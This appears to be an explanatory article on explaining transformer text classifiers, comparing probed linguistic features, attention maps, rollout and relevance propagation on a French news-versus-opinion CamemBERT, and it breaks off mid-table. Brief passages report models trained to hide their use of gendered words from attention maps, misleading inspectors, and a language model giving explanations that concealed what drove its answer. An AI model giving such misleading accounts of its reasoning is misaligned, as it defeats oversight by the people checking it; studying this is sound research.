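# Explaining Text Classifiers by Probed Linguistic Features and by Attention Maps

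## How a text classifier decides, and what an explanation of its decision must do

Text classification assigns a document to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, a positive or a negative review, or a news report or an opinion column. Older programs counted things that a person could name, such as particular words or exclamation marks, and anyone could trace a decision back to the counts and their weights. Transformers, which have largely replaced these programs, are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, called parameters, and their intermediate results are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to say why such a network gave its answer, in terms a person can understand and check.

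A classifier that separates French news articles from opinion pieces is a good example. Newspapers keep the two genres apart. Columnists and editorialists are openly subjective, while reporters learn to cite their sources, choose neutral words and write impersonal sentences. Linguists have described these habits in detail, so an explanation of the classifier's decisions could use features they have already named.

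*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) uses the RTBF-InfOpinion corpus, which holds 10,000 articles that the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF published on its website between 2012 and 2021, half of them opinion and half news. The labels come from the authors or from RTBF. The team drew the news articles mainly from sections covering the same subjects as the opinion articles, so that topic alone would not reveal the class. They used 8,000 articles for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test.

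The model is CamemBERT, a French transformer with 110 million parameters. It first learned to fill in randomly hidden words in 138 GB of French text. After further training on the 8,000 articles, it labels about 96% of the test articles correctly. On articles from *Le Soir*, a newspaper absent from the training data, the best version reached 90.5%. *CamemBERT 2.0* (2024) introduced two successors with more recent training data and a better tokenizer, but the experiments on news and opinion mostly use the original.

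### From a sentence to a class score

An RTBF opinion piece about a Belgian government divided over its budget contains the sentence "Ce qui se passe est d'une banalité affligeante" (roughly, "what is going on is distressingly banal"). CamemBERT correctly labels the article as opinion. The classifier normally takes the whole article as input, up to 512 tokens, but this sentence is enough to show the steps of classification.

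A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, punctuation marks or fragments of rarer words) and adds a start marker and an end marker. The model then looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each token and adds a second embedding that encodes the token's position. The word vector does not yet depend on context, so *banalité* has the same one in a sneering column as in a dictionary.

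Context comes in through attention. CamemBERT has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and every head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key (64 in this model). QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d stops these products from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then exponentiates each entry and divides it by the sum of its row, so that the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1.

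The following example uses made-up numbers. The three tokens are *une*, *banalité* and *affligeante*, d is 4, and the query of *banalité* is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *une* | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| *banalité* | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| *affligeante* | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |

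The head now adds up the three value vectors in these proportions. If the values, shortened here to two numbers each, are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (4, 2), the result is (2.91, 1.42), and most of it comes from *affligeante*. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one token contributes to the update of another in one head. Researchers have long disputed whether such weights explain the classifier's decision.

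The layer combines the results of its twelve heads, adds them to the existing vector for *banalité*, and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network. The next layer repeats the process with its own matrices. After the twelfth layer, 144 heads have combined information from the tokens, and each token's vector depends on the whole text.

The classifier takes the last layer's vector for the first token, the start marker, and discards the rest. This vector is called the final-layer embedding and written h below. Any property of the article that affects the label must do so through the 768 numbers in h.

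The classification head turns h into two scores. Bogaert and colleagues describe it as a dense layer, which takes weighted sums of all its inputs, followed by an output layer, with a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as the activation function. In the standard arrangement this amounts to

z = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where the W are learned matrices, the b are learned constants, and tanh squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. If z comes out as 2.1 for opinion and −1.3 for news, a final softmax converts the pair into a probability of about 97% for opinion. The tanh has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants an explanation. Without it, the head would be a plain weighted sum, and each direction in the embedding would have one fixed effect on the score. With it, the effect of a change in h depends on where h already is.

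### Fine-tuned and frozen models

A pre-trained model can be fine-tuned for a task like this, which adjusts both the encoder (the twelve layers) and the head. It can also be used as a frozen model, in which training changes only the head. Bogaert (2025), in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, trained both kinds many times on the RTBF corpus and kept the hundred of each with the closest accuracies. Both groups averaged 96.0% accuracy. Fine-tuning altered about 3.5 billion bits of the model, roughly two hundred times as many as the 18 million or so altered by training the head alone.

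So even before the encoder was trained on any genre labels, the pre-trained embedding contained enough information for a small classification head to tell a column from a dispatch. This is encouraging for an explanation in linguistic terms, because the encoder learns about French in general during pre-training.

The embeddings of the two kinds of model nevertheless look very different. Bogaert, Jean and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning is not (always) overfitting artifacts*, found that fine-tuning concentrates most of the information in a few dimensions. According to the full figures, reprinted in Bogaert's thesis, a single direction accounts for more than 95% of the variance among the embeddings after fine-tuning, whereas the frozen model needs more than 200 directions to cover as much. A fine-tuned embedding therefore mostly represents the classifier's decision, while a frozen one still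 resembles a general description of the text. Features may still be encoded in the remaining variance, but a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A global explanation describes how the classifier handles articles in general, for example, that it tends to label texts with many quoting verbs as news. A local explanation explains one decision about one article, which is what a reader or an editor usually wants.

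They also differ in quality, which researchers most often judge by two criteria, faithfulness and plausibility. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and plausibility as the extent to which a person finds it understandable and convincing. Bogaert and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, as accuracy about the algorithmic process that led to the prediction. An explanation could meet the first definition of faithfulness but not the second if it correctly identified which changes to an article would flip its label but did not describe what the model's 144 attention heads do to produce that label.

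The RTBF corpus suggests how an explanation can be both plausible and unfaithful. Its opinion articles average 705 tokens and its news articles 360. The model could read only 512 tokens, so many opinion articles were cut off mid-sentence, while most news articles ended with a full stop and then the end marker. In *TIPECS*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2023) developed a cleaning method to find and remove clues like this one, which help on one dataset but cannot be expected to help on another. They trained CamemBERT, ranked the tokens by their computed influence on its predictions, and inspected the list by hand. Bogaert documents that the first list for news included the signature of the press agency Belga and the full stop fused with the end marker, while the first list for opinion included *bref* ("in short"), *sinon* ("otherwise") and *puisqu'il* ("because he").

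Suppose that early model labelled a long column as opinion because the text broke off in mid-sentence, but an editor who asked why was told that the column contains *bref* and *puisqu'il*, connectives used in arguing a case. Any editor would accept this explanation, which describes the column well but is wrong about how the classifier decided. To check, one could trim the column back to its last full stop, leaving the connectives in place, and see whether the label changed. The team trimmed every text in the corpus this way, so the finished version no longer contains the clue.

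Language models that write their own explanations have failed in the same way. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case in which a model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws. Either explanation might be convincing on its own, but together they show that the order of the options affected the answer, and neither explanation mentions that order.

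Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, there are no known true explanations to compare with. Researchers can construct them for toy tasks, but nobody has them for real texts such as a column about the Belgian budget. In one toy task, Loncour and colleagues trained models on ten-word sentences in which the classes differed only in the name, John or James. The method they were testing gave high relevance only to the name.

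### Two answers to one question

One way to explain why the classifier labeled the budget article as opinion is to show the article with some of its words shaded. The shading may show attention weights, which makes it an attention map, or how much each word contributed to the class score, which makes it a relevance map. Some authors call both attention maps. Bogaert and colleagues compute relevance by starting from the model's output and dividing it backwards, layer by layer, until every token has a share. In a relevance map, *affligeante* might appear in dark blue and *une* in white.

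Shaded text is appealing largely because readers can take it in at a glance, but it can only highlight words that are present. Loncour and colleagues built a second toy task in which the absence of the name John marked one of the classes, so the sentences in that class had no decisive word to highlight. Shading also cannot show that a news report lacks first-person pronouns, nor can it show a property of the whole article, such as its average word length, or a relation between distant words.

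The other answer is a list of linguistic features, which are named, measurable properties of a text. For example, an article's embedding might indicate many evaluative adjectives, first-person pronouns and no reported speech. To obtain the list, a researcher trains probes, small classifiers that predict a feature from the embedding, and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes probing among the explanation methods for models of CamemBERT's type. According to Bogaert, relying on a frozen encoder only makes sense if other means, such as linguistic ones, can explain the embeddings it produces.

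An answer of this second kind is a proxy explanation. It uses features that a probe can predict from the final-layer embedding in place of an account of the computation. It does not trace how the layers produced the embedding or how the head combined its 768 numbers, so it cannot meet the stricter definition of faithfulness.

Defenders of a list of probed features can reply that it is meant to give only some of the grounds for a decision. People often give and accept such explanations. An editor might say "I filed it under opinion because of the sarcasm" without listing everything else that played a part. But the editor would be wrong if the sarcasm had played no part, and a list of probed features runs the same risk, since a feature can be present in the embedding without affecting the label.

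A proxy explanation is easy to confuse with a surrogate model, which is a simpler model trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs. LIME, a widely used surrogate method that Palikhe and colleagues describe, approximates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text with a model simple enough to interpret, and presents that model's word weights as the explanation. Training a surrogate does not require access to the classifier's internals, so one built on counts of adjectives and pronouns could match CamemBERT's label on every test article even if CamemBERT's embedding encoded neither count. Probes predict linguistic features from the embedding itself, so they can show that it contains information about the adjectives and pronouns, but they do not reproduce the step from that information to the label.

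## Whether attention weights explain a decision

An attention map needs no surrogate or probe. CamemBERT already computes attention weights when it labels an article, so one only has to save them and shade the words accordingly. This convenience partly explains the method's popularity. Palikhe and colleagues still list two programs for displaying attention, BertViz and exBERT, among the explanation methods for models of this type.

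### From 38 million weights to one shade per word

For an article of 512 tokens, each of CamemBERT's 144 attention heads produces a table of 512 by 512 weights, or about 38 million weights across all heads. A map shows only one number per token, so it must leave out nearly all of them. The usual choice is to keep the start marker's row from each table in the last layer, because the classification head receives that marker's vector. This leaves twelve rows, one per attention head. Averaging them gives each token one weight, and the map shades words with higher weights darker.

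Averaging counts all twelve attention heads equally. If one head gives *affligeante* a weight of 0.90 and the other eleven give it 0.02, the average is 0.09, and the word looks pale even if the head that gave it 0.90 did most to determine the label.

Using the last layer causes a more serious problem. In the first layer, a weight on *banalité* refers to the vector of that word and its position. By the twelfth, eleven layers have mixed information from other vectors into the vector at that position. A large weight there may mostly reflect information that came from *affligeante*, but the map shades *banalité*.

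In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how closely attention weights match each token's effect on a prediction. They trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. (After "the key to the cabinets" it should be singular.) They then replaced each token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared the ranking of tokens by this change with the ranking by attention weight. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average over 2,000 sentences was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, which is the layer people usually display.

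### The case against attention weights

The dispute over attention as explanation began with an older kind of network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector for each word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight and passes the weighted sum to an output layer. With only one set of weights, there is no layer or head to choose. The tasks included seven two-class problems, among them film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries, as well as question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

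If the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with their rankings by two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes.

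| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes or not | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

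A τ of 0.37 means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher in the last column, for the averaging network, which processes each word separately before the attention layer, so the weight on a word applies to that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the BiLSTM because its weights apply to vectors that other words have already influenced.

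Their other two experiments changed only the weights. In the first, they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. One negative film review had a predicted probability of 0.01 of being positive, and much of the attention fell on *waste*. Shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word had a very large weight.

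In the second, they searched for "adversarial" weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that have no word in common. For the film review, the search found weights concentrated on *was*, and the prediction stayed at 0.01. In every dataset, there were many texts for which very different weights gave practically the same output. The clearest exception was the summaries of patients who had diabetes, where a few words seem to determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

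Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations and that researchers should stop presenting it as if it did. They also acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth about a model, and that the attention layer might rarely produce the adversarial weights by itself. They added that a text may contain several sufficient grounds for a label, so a second map need not prove the first wrong. This last point would defend a map offered as a non-exhaustive explanation, but it is hard to see the word *was* as a ground for calling a film bad.

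### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A BiLSTM learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings lead to the same number.

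Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments with the same type of BiLSTM. They first trained it with all attention weights fixed at the same value, to test whether the tasks needed attention. On AG News the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and on the newsgroups from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets from the later experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary.

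For a fairer version of the adversarial test, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text it minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the adversary (a) and the base model (b). TVD is the difference between the predictions, which for two classes is simply the difference in probability, and KL is a measure of how far the two sets of weights diverge. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. On the film reviews, one such adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average difference in prediction of 0.014 and an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, although they had exaggerated how easily. In the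 phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", their search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

The remaining experiment favours attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, and tested it with four sets of attention weights. On the film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights imposed from the BiLSTM, and 0.700 with weights imposed from the adversary. Results on the other datasets were similar, except for one medical task where the adversary's weights worked as well as the BiLSTM's.

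The trained weights therefore pick out words that help to predict the class, but this does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words in a particular decision. *Brilliant* is a sign of a good review for any classifier or reader, and the adversary reached the same predictions with weights that were much less useful as a guide. The experiment supports the plausibility of attention maps more than their faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention explains a decision depends on which of the two one wants.

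### What carries over to transformers

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the studies that followed. Fewer than half of the experimental studies in their overview included a transformer, and most used only one or two tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. They cite a finding by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) that limits how far the shuffling results apply. When a recurrent network classifies a single text, its attention layer works much like a gate, and altering the weights has little effect on performance. In transformers, and in tasks with two texts such as translation, altering them reduces performance considerably.

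This makes sense for CamemBERT, where attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Without it, no word could affect the start marker. But the mixing of vectors is a greater problem than in a BiLSTM with one attention layer, because it happens in all twelve layers.

A transformer's attention map can also mislead even when the model depends on its attention mechanism. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained several networks, including BERT, on data with a gender bias. An extra term in the training objective penalised attention to gendered words such as pronouns. The models still used these words, but they no longer stood out in the maps, and people who inspected the maps thought the models were unbiased.

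The review also casts doubt on the correlation test that both sides had accepted. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and other methods, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, so low agreement with a gradient is weak evidence against attention in particular. Removing words provides better evidence. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that deleting the words attention ranked highest changed the decision less often than deleting the words gradients ranked highest, although their model was also recurrent.

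Attention works better for global explanations. Bibal and colleagues cite work on BERT in which particular heads follow grammatical relations, for example from a verb to its direct object. These patterns help explain how the model handles syntax, but an editor can't learn from them why one column counts as opinion.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion, though on other kinds of task. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in text-generating transformers. This raised the tokens' attention weights by 16 to 24%. Retrieval of earlier context did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Removing such tokens from the text,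 however, harmed predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, and that the amount of attention they receive is a poor guide to their importance. They checked the increase in attention only at short distances, so the test is less decisive for distant words.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model had to avoid a certain word. The share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so an attention map would not have distinguished the two outcomes. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) is closer to the classifier on press articles because it uses RoBERTa, the English model whose design CamemBERT follows. The task was to select passages that support an answer, and a learned gate controlled how much of the information gathered by attention from each passage reached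 the prediction. The gate let through 89% from supporting passages and about half from irrelevant ones, and the ranking score rose slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914, where 1 is perfect. The small gain suggests that the mismatch between attention and usefulness is real but does not always hurt performance much.

None of these three experiments repeats the 2019 tests on a transformer that classifies whole documents. Still, the standard view is now that raw attention weights should not be read as importance. Even *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), which defends attention, grants that the weights influence the output only indirectly.

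### Measuring a word's effect on the output

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recommends saliency methods for finding the words that mattered most for a prediction, because they are designed for this purpose and compute each word's effect on the output. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, and the vector it applies to may already contain information from other words. Saliency methods usually cover the whole path from the word embeddings to the class score. Attention weights are easy to extract, but computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one additional backward pass.

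The simplest of these methods is occlusion. With f for the class score, the saliency of word i is

f(text) − f(text with the embedding of word i set to zero).

Gradient-times-input instead multiplies the word's embedding by the gradient of f at that word. Bastings and Filippova stress that the gradient alone measures only sensitivity. If a score is 3x and x is 0, the gradient is 3, but x has contributed nothing to the score, and the product is correctly 0. Another problem arises when a classifier is confident, because its output may have levelled off, leaving all gradients close to zero. Integrated gradients, a third method, averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one.

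These methods have their own faults. A text with a word blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the input is odd rather than because the word was important. Bibal and colleagues add that attention would still be useful if it could explain decisions, because the model learns it anyway and no separate tool would be needed. They also say the dispute prompted attempts to make attention a better explanation. Some researchers train it to match words that people have marked as important, which mainly helps plausibility. Others try to trace the weights back to the original words.

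### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a repair of the second kind. It starts from the fact that each layer adds the result of attention to the vector that was already there. To represent this, rollout averages the attention weights W of a layer (themselves an average over heads) with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token keeping its own vector:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

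It then multiplies the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left. Each path from an input word to the start marker gets the product of the weights along it, and the word's total is the sum of these products over all its paths.

In an invented example, a model has two layers and three tokens. In the second layer, the start marker's attention weights are 0.2 on itself, 0.6 on *banalité* and 0.2 on *affligeante*. A raw attention map would therefore make *banalité* three times as dark as *affligeante*. After averaging with the identity matrix, the row is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second to fourth columns here show the averaged rows of the first layer.

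| Position | From the start marker | From *banalité* | From *affligeante* | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *banalité* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| *affligeante* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rollout | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | |

For *affligeante* the sum is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. *Affligeante* now scores slightly higher than *banalité*, because much of what the start marker took from the position of *banalité* had come from *affligeante*.

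On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the effect of blanking out tokens from 0.29 to 0.71. A second test is closer to the present case because it used a DistilBERT fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 examples, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout seems to have helped little for that model.

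One reason may be that rollout ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the classification head. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the rollout map as an approximation of how information spreads, distinct from what happens to the vectors. Although rollout produces a better attention map, the map is the same for every class. For the article on the Belgian budget, it would highlight the same words for "opinion" as for "news".

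### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A relevance map starts at the other end, with the class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes it back through the network. At each layer, every unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

Here xⱼ is the value of input j, wⱼᵢ is the weight connecting it to unit i, and Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i. Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and this conservation rule is written Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ.

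Suppose that three hidden units contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the opinion score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, count only positive contributions at this step, so the first unit gets 3/4 of the relevance, the second 1/4 and the third nothing. In the layer below, *affligeante* contributed 4 to the first unit and *banalité* contributed 1, so the unit's 0.75 splits into 0.60 and 0.15. *Banalité* contributed 1 to the second unit and *est* contributed 4, so its 0.25 splits into 0.05 and 0.20. In total, *affligeante* gets 0.60, and *banalité* and *est* get 0.20 each, which still add up to 1.

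Two operations in a transformer cause problems for this scheme. The first adds a layer's input to its output. If the two numbers are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. These shares add up correctly but are far too large. The second multiplies attention weights by value vectors. In a product such as 2 × 3, each factor is responsible for the whole result, so the rule gives each the full relevance and the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares by their absolute size, which gives about 0.503 and 0.497 in the first case and 0.5 each in the second.

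Relevance then has to be combined with attention. For each layer, the method multiplies the relevance R of every attention weight by the gradient ∇A of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

Ā = I + meanₕ(∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. As in rollout, the procedure then multiplies the matrices of all layers and reads off the start marker's row. Unlike rollout, it can give different maps for opinion and news. But the conservation rule holds only for the backward pass. After the multiplication by gradients, the final numbers no longer divide up the class score, so a share of 0.60 on the map does not mean that the word supplied 60% of the decision.

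The published evidence for this method is stronger on images than on text. Chefer and colleagues erased an image's most relevant pixels first and measured the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the amount erased. Accuracy was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout, and 24.0% with raw attention from the last layer, where lower is better because it means the erased pixels mattered. An older form of LRP scored 41.9%, much worse than raw attention, so the details of the propagation rules matter a great deal. For text, Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and compared the top 10 to 80 tokens with passages that people had marked as reasons for the rating. Their method matched these passages better than all the others, but this test measures agreement with human readers, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

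Later work has not settled on this version either. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) cites a 2022 comparison in which LRP with other rules for attention layers did better than both rollout and a 2021 method by Chefer's group. The general objection to raw attention still holds. A token can receive much attention without being important for the class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of image explanations, also points out.

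### What no shading of words can show

Attention maps and relevance maps both assign weights to words, and some of their limits come from this format. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, rank highlighted words among the least abstract kinds of explanation because highlights can refer only to specific tokens. Bastings and Filippova support saliency methods but call a collection of word weights an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

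Attention maps do not show a word's syntactic role. French *il* can mean "he", or it can be the empty subject of an impersonal sentence such as *il est regrettable que* ("it is regrettable that"). Even if the classifier distinguishes the two, a darkly shaded *il* looks the same on the map in both cases, so a reader can only guess the construction from the surrounding words.

Saliency scores for single words also misrepresent combinations of words. For example, a classifier might label a text as opinion if it contains *bref* or *sinon*. When a text contains both, occlusion removes one word at a time and the remaining word is still enough for the label, so both words get a saliency of zero although together they decide it. If the classifier instead requires both words, each gets full credit, as if it alone had decided the label. Some extensions score pairs of words, but the number of pairs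 grows quickly with text length (a text of 512 tokens has about 131,000), and shading cannot display them.

Text length, which could help a classifier on the RTBF corpus, is not a property of any single word. The position of the end marker would indicate length most directly, but Chefer and colleagues leave such special tokens out of their maps. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes attributing relevance to positions as well as words. This might reveal a reliance on length, although the result would no longer be an ordinary shaded text.

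The absence of a word is the hardest case to explain. If CamemBERT labels a dispatch as news partly because it never contains *je*, the conservation rule still distributes all the relevance among the words that are present.

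## How much word-level explanations change with the training seed

A relevance map explains one trained model, and training involves chance. Programmers control that chance with a seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random number generator. During fine-tuning, the seed determines the starting weights of CamemBERT's classification head, the order of the training articles, and which 10% of neurons dropout switches off at each step to reduce overfitting. The choice of seed is arbitrary. If two seeds produce equally accurate classifiers but different maps, an editor who asks why a column was classified as opinion will get an explanation that depends partly on which seed was used.

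Relevance propagation is deterministic, so a trained model always gives the same map for the same article. Any differences between maps from different seeds must therefore come from training.

### Two hundred copies of one classifier

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times on the same 8,000 RTBF articles and changed nothing but the seed. Accuracy on the 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, so some models were clearly better than others. To find a group without significant differences, the team compared the best accuracy in a group, a, with the worst, b:

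z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average of a and b, and n is the number of test articles. The team treated a z above 1.96 as a significant difference. For all 200 models z is about 5.0, and for the 150 with the closest accuracies it is 2.07, still slightly too high. The 100 closest ranged from 95.0% to 95.7%, a difference of only seven articles between the best and the worst. Their z is 1.05, so the team calls them equivalent. This selection is on the strict side, because the textbook formula for two separate samples has 2/n in place of 1/n, which gives a smaller z. A larger test set would reveal smaller differences, so finding 100 equivalent models would then require training more of them.

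Equivalent models can still label a particular article differently, so the team compared maps only where the models gave the same label. They chose two news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens. For each text, they joined 50 of the 100 maps end to end, did the same with the other 50, and correlated the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times. Identical maps would give a correlation of 1 and random maps 0. The correlation was 0.13 for the first text (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) and 0.38 for the second (0.31 to 0.45). Using the 100 most accurate models instead gave similar correlations (0.15 and 0.42).

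A few odd models might have caused these low figures, so the team also looked at individual maps. In one news passage, a motion from a socialist opposition asks the government to coordinate its action with the European Union. With seeds 1 and 2, the maps highlight punctuation, quotation marks, the conjunctions *que* ("that") and *et* ("and"), and the first words of clauses. With seed 3, the map highlights the political actors *partis* ("parties"), *gouvernement* and *l'Union européenne*. All three models correctly label the passage as news. Depending on the seed, a reader who saw only one map would think that the classifier responds either to the text's structure or to its subject.

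Bogaert and colleagues conclude that explaining a single model is not enough, and that researchers should describe how explanations vary over equivalent models. They give the example of an automated judgment for which a litigant could receive many quite different explanations, with nothing in the algorithm to favour one of them. A map may still be right about the particular model that a court or newspaper uses, but the explanation then applies only to that copy, and retraining on the same articles could change it.

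### The single-word assumption

The obvious way to show a reader 100 maps of one article is to average them. In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert (2024) turned this into an explicit assumption about what people can understand. They assume that an explanation scores each word separately, not in pairs or larger combinations, and gives it one number, not, say, one per attention head. If the numbers vary between models, the explanation shows only their mean. Bogaert acknowledges that this is a working hypothesis, unsupported by experiments on human readers.

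Under this assumption, a set of maps is informative if the average map has strong contrasts and the individual maps stay close to it. Bogaert and Standaert define the two quantities as follows:

signal = the variance, over the words, of each word's mean relevance

noise = the mean, over the words, of each word's variance between models

The signal is zero if the average map is a uniform grey, and the noise is zero if all models give the same map.

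Bogaert reports results for 20 articles, ten with fewer than 50 words and ten with more than 400. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed at roughly 0.25, meaning the noise was about four times the signal. Averaging over m models divides the noise by m, so it takes about 40 models to bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal. The signal also shrank as more models entered the average, because together they covered more words and flattened the map. The signal was always lower than for a simpler classifier built on linguistic features, which gives the same map every time because its training has only one solution.

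An average map can also misrepresent the individual models. If half of them relied on punctuation and half on political nouns, the map would show both in a medium shade, which would be wrong for every model. Bogaert plotted 100 maps in two dimensions to look for such groups and saw no clear clusters, but describes this as a very small analysis.

### Correlation with the average map

Signal and noise have a more basic defect, which a made-up example shows. The table gives the relevance of four words in five models, on an arbitrary scale.

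| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ce* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *est* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *banalité* | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| *affligeante* | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

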